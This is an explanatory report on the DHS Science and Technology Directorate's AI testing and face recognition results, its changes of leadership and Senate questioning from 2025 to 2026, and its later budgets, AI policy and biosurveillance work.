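The face recognition directive led to the Directorate's most visible results, which DHS published on 17 January 2025, three days before the change of administration. The department had identified fourteen uses of the technology and reported on eight, according to HSToday's *Results of 2024 Report on DHS's Use of Facial Recognition*. The Directorate's Maryland Test Facility tested the most significant uses, and other findings came from operating statistics and outside tests.

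One was the checkpoint camera that the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) uses to compare a traveller's face with an ID card. The Directorate tested it in 2023 and 2024 with more than 1,600 volunteers. Nextgov's *TSA's facial recognition tech is highly accurate, review says* (2025) reports that it worked more than 99 per cent of the time and took 23 seconds per person on average. Black volunteers had the lowest matching success rate, at 98 per cent.

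A TSA prototype for travellers in the PreCheck programme did worse. The software that checks whether a picture contains a face was right between 88 and 97 per cent of the time, depending on skin tone, race, gender and age. In response, TSA added a step in which staff take the photograph manually, which adds two or three seconds.

For some Customs and Border Protection systems, success rates differed between groups by up to 3 percentage points, with 97 per cent the lowest for any group. Biometric Update's *DHS releases 'comprehensive' report on use of face biometric systems* quotes the department's caution that this round of testing could reliably detect only differences of 5 per cent or more, so the smaller gaps might be due to chance. A real gap of 2 points would mean 20,000 extra failures for every million people in the affected group, which would justify paying for a larger test. Petersen's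 *Report Details Accuracy, Reliability of DHS Facial Recognition Tech* (2025) quotes Hysen as saying that the technologies "performed extremely well for diverse demographic groups", which is fair for the checkpoint cameras but too generous for the PreCheck prototype.

### Results and plans in January 2025

The Directorate had also worked on standards. *DHS Response to the National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act* (Brewer, 2025) lists an AI standards roadmap from December 2024 and an international standard, published in October 2024, for measuring how biometric systems perform across demographic groups. Directorate staff edited the international standard and spent four years on it, so the work began before Kusnezov arrived. The Directorate also co-chaired a federal group on AI standards with NIST, which provided some of the coordination Mace had asked for.

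Other offices had finished or advanced their parts of the roadmap. In October 2024, FedScoop reported the outcomes of the three generative AI pilots. FEMA had concluded that it first needed to improve users' understanding of AI. By then, the department had hired 31 of the 50 AI specialists it wanted. According to CISA's *Artificial Intelligence*, the agency carried out its pilot on finding security flaws.

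| Work | Office | Position in January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Tests of airport and border face recognition | Directorate, with other DHS offices | Public results |
| Tests of remote identity software | Directorate | Public results, except details on fake ID cards |
| Biometric testing standard, AI standards roadmap | Directorate | Complete |
| Guideline on standards for buying AI | Directorate | In preparation |
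| Test and evaluation working group, action plan | Directorate | Known from the 2024 roadmap |
| Federated AI testbed | Directorate | Plan |
| Generative AI pilots | Homeland Security Investigations, Citizenship and Immigration Services, FEMA | Complete, with public outcomes |
| AI for finding security flaws | CISA | Pilot complete |

Brewer's report on standards does not mention the testbed, though such a report would not have to. The Maryland facility was running the face recognition tests before DHS announced the testbed, so they do not count as the testbed's first results.

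The department's Inspector General audited the wider AI effort and published the findings shortly after Kusnezov left. DHS had adopted an AI strategy in 2020 but never wrote a plan to carry it out, according to Nextgov's *DHS must do more to appropriately govern AI, watchdog finds* (2025). The auditors made twenty recommendations, and DHS agreed with all of them. One was for the AI Task Force to evaluate and update the strategy, according to Biometric Update's *DHS's compliance with AI privacy, civil liberties requirements lacking, IG says*. Another was for the AI Policy Working Group to develop the risk management framework that DHS had promised in September 2023.

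## The change of leadership, 2025 to 2026

Four people ran the Directorate in 2025. Kusnezov left on 10 January, ten days before Donald Trump began his second term, and two temporary heads followed him. In December the Senate confirmed Pedro Allende, a lawyer who had been running a state agency in Florida.

### Two temporary heads

Kusnezov joined the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit focused on nuclear and biological dangers, as vice president for science and technology. He led its work on how AI and other emerging technologies affect nuclear and biological security. His NTI biography now lists him as former staff but gives no departure date. It does not describe his views on AI, but it links to a post on NTI's FutureSafe Innovation Forum. The post argues that business now dominates innovation, whereas governments drove past disruptions to global security. Kusnezov had made a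 similar point about commercial markets while in office.

Julie Brewer, Kusnezov's deputy since 2023, took over as acting head. The American Institute of Physics profile *Julie Brewer* dates her appointment to 11 January, while a copy of Wikipedia's *Under Secretary of Homeland Security for Science and Technology* gives 20 January. The earlier date is more likely because a deputy normally steps in as soon as the head leaves. An editor could easily have assumed 20 January because it was inauguration day.

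By early September 2025 Daniel Tamburello was in charge. A copy of the DHS leadership page from 8 September lists the Under Secretary's post as vacant and Tamburello as the "Senior Official Performing the Duties", a title for someone who does the work of a vacant post without formally being its acting holder. According to IDGA's conference biography, *Honorable Daniel Tamburello*, he had held the equivalent position in the department's intelligence office from February to August, so he must have moved in August or the first week of September. He was a retired Marine officer who had spent 16 years as a systems engineer at MITRE, a non-profit research contractor.

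Trump nominated Allende on 6 May 2025, according to AIP's *Pedro Allende*, and the Senate's homeland security committee held a hearing on his nomination on 24 July. The Congressional Record shows that the Senate confirmed him on 18 December by 53 votes to 43.

| Head of the Directorate | Status | Start |
|---|---|---|
| Dimitri Kusnezov | Confirmed | September 2022 |
| Julie Brewer | Acting | 11 January 2025 |
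| Daniel Tamburello | Performing the duties | August or early September 2025 |
| Pedro Allende | Confirmed | December 2025 |

IDGA's *Honorable Pedro Allende* says he joined the department in December 2025, and by mid-January he was touring ports and airports in California as Under Secretary. Some accounts put his confirmation in January 2026, probably because they follow a news release of 20 January, which Dallas Express' *Pedro M. Allende Confirmed As DHS Under Secretary For Science And Technology* (2026) reported the same day.

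The close vote reveals little about senators' views of Allende himself, because it covered 97 nominations at once, including those of ambassadors, federal prosecutors and the chairman of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. The same vote filled the nuclear weapons post for which Obama had nominated Kusnezov in 2016.

### Hassan's questions

At the July hearing, Maggie Hassan, a New Hampshire Democrat, asked Allende about AI. *Nominations of Pedro Allende, Sean Plankey, Christopher Fox, and Edward O'Connell* (Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, 2026) contains the full exchange.

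Hassan began by asking all four nominees what they would do if the President told them to break the law. Allende thought this very unlikely, but said that if it happened he would consult the department's lawyers, and resign if he still disagreed with their reading of the law. She asked again whether he was committed to following the law, and he said he was.

She then said that under the department's 2024 AI Roadmap, the Directorate was to build what was needed to evaluate the risk that "terrorists and criminals could misuse powerful AI models". This goes further than press accounts of the roadmap, which describe a testbed for AI systems that the department and its partners use. Allende did not question her description.

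Hassan pointed out that OpenAI had just released a model that it classified, for the first time, as highly capable of producing biological harm. The model was ChatGPT agent, and OpenAI had described the classification as a precaution, made without definite evidence that the model could help a novice make a weapon. She asked how Allende would prioritise particular types of AI risk, and how he would decide.

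Allende replied that he was "an attorney and a manager". He said that he had a strong technical interest and studied the material, "but I am not a scientist or an engineer", and that he would consult the Directorate's experts. He added that the kind of model mattered, such as whether it was a small language model and whether it was open or closed, and offered to go through the options with her staff.

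Hassan asked if he was concerned about the risk from AI. He said he was, and that his department in Florida had written a policy on AI use that covered privacy and what staff could disclose to a model. She said he must then have some experience of setting priorities among risks, and that the danger was "on our doorstep". She asked whether he felt any urgency and how he planned to stay focused on the most serious threats.

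"I absolutely feel urgency behind it," he said, but the Florida department and the Directorate had such different scopes that "I cannot relate one to the other."

"How are you qualified for the job?" Hassan asked.

Allende said his legal work had involved highly technical matters and that he had started his firm's cybersecurity practice. He had a master's degree in decision and information science and had long worked with scientists, engineers and data analysts. He said he was "very happy and comfortable working with people much smarter than I", and saw his task as enabling them to do their jobs.

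By then Hassan had run out of time. She said the issue was whether the technologists understood the risks, would put up guardrails and would set priorities, and not necessarily how smart they were, although that helped. She promised to follow up.

Allende did not rank any risks at the hearing. The distinction between open and closed models is relevant, since a company can withdraw a closed model but cannot recall an open one that people have already downloaded. But it distinguishes between products rather than between the harms Hassan had asked about. The committee's printed record includes Allende's written answers to questions sent after the hearing, where he could reply at greater length.

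### A scientist or a manager

The main argument for appointing a scientist as Under Secretary is that the Under Secretary serves as the Secretary's science adviser. Suppose a company announces that its new model could help someone make a pathogen, and the Secretary wants to know by evening whether to worry. The answer depends on how much the model adds to what a person could learn from textbooks and a search engine, and whether that person could do the laboratory work at all. The Directorate's staff can help answer these questions, but someone has to think to ask them and then choose between two specialists who disagree. A person who has spent years designing experiments or judging simulations has had practice at this.

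Kusnezov's doctorate was in nuclear theory, though, so he too would have needed a biologist to explain how hard it is to grow a dangerous virus.

One argument for appointing a manager is that auditors had found missing project plans and infrastructure research that nobody had ranked by risk. These administrative failures persisted under Kusnezov, a physicist with two decades in government. Senator Ashley Moody, a Florida Republican, said Allende's Florida department had a budget of about $1 billion and nearly 1,000 employees, which is more than twice the Directorate's staff. Allende had also worked at DHS, on policy for protecting infrastructure.

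His best example at the hearing was a project that required no research. After Hurricane Ian knocked out communications in southwest Florida, his department helped deploy Starlink satellite equipment 56 hours after landfall so that shops and pharmacies could reconnect. Border agencies and fire services often need the same kind of help from someone who knows what is on the market and can get it delivered.

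Another answer shows the limits of this approach. Allende said that Florida had sent Chinese drones to the University of South Florida for security testing, but that he was not aware of the results, which an adviser has to know even if a manager who commissions the test does not.

The manager's case seems the stronger one for running the Directorate, but it is weaker for advising the Secretary, which is what Hassan was asking about. But ranking risks is partly a manager's skill. Without knowing any biology, Allende could have said that he would start with the harms that could kill the most people, among those the Directorate could do something about.

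### Private suppliers and the World Cup

Allende clarified his priorities when he testified to the House Committee on Homeland Security on 21 January 2026. His written statement appears in *Oversight of the Department of Homeland Security* (2026), alongside one from Ha McNeill, the acting head of the Transportation Security Administration. He promised to "seek out and adopt private sector solutions whenever possible", because existing products reach the field sooner. He said the Directorate would measure success by "outcomes delivered to operators and the American people", not by research alone.

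He had already described this order of preference to the Senate. Asked about drones that threaten public places, he said he would first find out what the components needed. He would then look for technology that was already available or needed only small changes, and turn to specialised research if necessary. With drones, he expected to lean "very heavily on the first two".

Kusnezov had also taken requests from the components and looked for products already on sale, but the two leaders differed in emphasis. Kusnezov kept saying that somebody had to look beyond those requests, while Allende's statement contains a few general phrases about emerging threats and far more about current operations. It describes visits to Los Angeles International Airport, two seaports, a centre that monitors air and sea traffic, and SoFi Stadium, which was preparing for the 2026 World Cup. It also mentions a new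 DHS office for buying drones and counter-drone equipment quickly.

Allende's spoken answers were similar. In the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Homeland Republicans Examine Responsibilities of CISA, TSA, & S&T* (2026), he said that applications to a Directorate programme had risen by 50 per cent. The programme limits the legal liability of companies that sell approved anti-terrorism technology. He attributed the rise to the World Cup, the 2028 Olympics and the country's 250th anniversary celebrations.

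Buying from private companies also depended on Congress. Until 30 September 2024 the Directorate could use "other transaction authority", which lets an agency make research and prototype agreements outside the normal purchasing rules. Such agreements are easier for small companies that have never dealt with the government. Allende testified that the expiry of this authority had "brought to a halt various efforts" and asked Congress to restore it. The authority expired while Kusnezov was still in office, so part of the slowdown predates the new administration.

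The written statement does not mention AI, though Hassan had pressed Allende on the subject only six months earlier. Kusnezov's 2022 statement to the Senate did not mention AI either, but AI was a much bigger public issue by 2026.

### The AI programmes after the repeal

Trump repealed Executive Order 14110, Biden's 2023 order on AI, on his first day back in office. The repeal did not by itself end the AI Task Force, which Mayorkas had created six months before the order, or the federated AI testbed, which came from the department's own roadmap. A new Secretary could therefore keep either one or let it lapse.

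The evidence about what happened to the task force and the testbed is indirect. The task force had lost both its chairmen by September 2025, when the DHS leadership page listed Antoine McCord as Chief Information Officer in place of Hysen. GovWin IQ's *DHS Artificial Intelligence Efforts Sustain Momentum and Funding* (2025), an August survey of the department's AI work, covers the generative AI pilots, the recruitment of specialists and an internal chatbot, but not the task force or the testbed. GovWin IQ writes for companies looking for government contracts, so it had little reason to list a committee, though an operating testbed would have interested its readers more.

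GovWin IQ, a trade publication, reports that the 2026 budget still funded AI testing, including $180,000 for an AI expert within the Directorate's "AI Testing and Evaluation" activities to improve AI governance across DHS. That figure is not the total for AI testing, and it has not been confirmed in the department's own budget papers. The same summary gives $137 million, about 760 times as much, for the national rollout of a Customs and Border Protection scanning platform that will supply data to AI models.

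The administration requested $759 million for the Directorate for fiscal year 2026, $17 million more than the year before, according to GovWin IQ's *Department of Homeland Security FY 2026 Budget Request Highlights*. The Directorate ended up with about $830 million. For 2027 the administration requested $73.9 million for research on cyber security, infrastructure and resilience, according to GovWin IQ's *Department of Homeland Security FY 2027 Budget Request Highlights*. That sum includes "AI security and assurance technologies", where assurance means evidence that a system works as intended. The summary does not give a separate amount for AI.

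The directorate's work shifted towards the border. HSToday's *Science and Technology Directorate Shares 2025 Year in Review* (2026) describes a "renewed emphasis" on securing it. Nancy Mace had wanted roughly the same from the AI Task Force in 2023.

The department also kept its general AI policy, with changes. A revised directive took effect in September 2026 and mostly matches the 2025 version, according to *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* (Wilkinson, 2026). The directive still prohibits improper large-scale surveillance, but the Chief AI Officer can now waive any requirement, including the prohibitions, if the waiver is consistent with law and government-wide policy. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, told Wilkinson that "a rule that comes with its own off switch is not a rule". He noted that waivers need no independent review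 by the privacy or civil rights offices, no notice to Congress and no expiry date.

Bowman's other objection is to the reuse of AI models, which the directive requires DHS to share across the department and with the rest of the government. He warned that one component might adopt a model that another had built for a different mission, and that the privacy and civil rights analysis might look entirely different for the new use. A model's test results may also not hold for a new use. One fake-face detector that the Directorate's researchers tested was faultless in office light but failed badly in the dark, so the first result would mislead an office that borrowed the software for night work. Sharing models therefore increases the need for the independent assessments that the testbed was supposed to provide.

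### Autumn 2026

By September 2026, detecting biological threats was one of the Directorate's top three priorities. *DHS plans 'large investments' in biosurveillance as it ramps up capabilities* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports on a public discussion with Brewer, who was by then deputy again, and two of the Directorate's senior scientists. Brewer said New York's subway already had boxes holding about sixteen detection technologies under test. The Directorate was considering new test sites, possibly in Austin, Miami and Seattle, and would hire staff for the work.

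Some of this sounded like Kusnezov. David Alexander, the Directorate's senior science adviser, said the solution would be "a convergence and blend of technologies", and Brewer asked companies to go beyond incremental improvements. The presence of Alexander and the chief scientist, Samuel Howerton, fits Allende's promise to rely on experts.

The Directorate also used AI in this work. In September it opened a competition for algorithms that identify biological threats, with nearly $1 million in prizes, according to Newsroom America. It also expanded the tests of remote identity software that began under Kusnezov, the clearest continuation of his AI testing programme. Newsroom America reports that the new parts include document checks, selfie matching, attack detection and the sharing of deepfake data. In late October the Directorate reported that first responders had tried out a four-legged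 robot in El Paso.

None of these projects tests frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems, for dangerous abilities. A detector in a subway might catch a pathogen after its release, but it cannot show whether a chatbot helped someone make it. In November 2024, the Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute set up a federal group to test models for national security risks. DHS joined, though partly through CISA. The Directorate may have contributed to such tests since then without announcing it, because results about biological weapons are often secret. Its public work up to the start of December 2026 gives no sign that it has built the capacity Hassan described.
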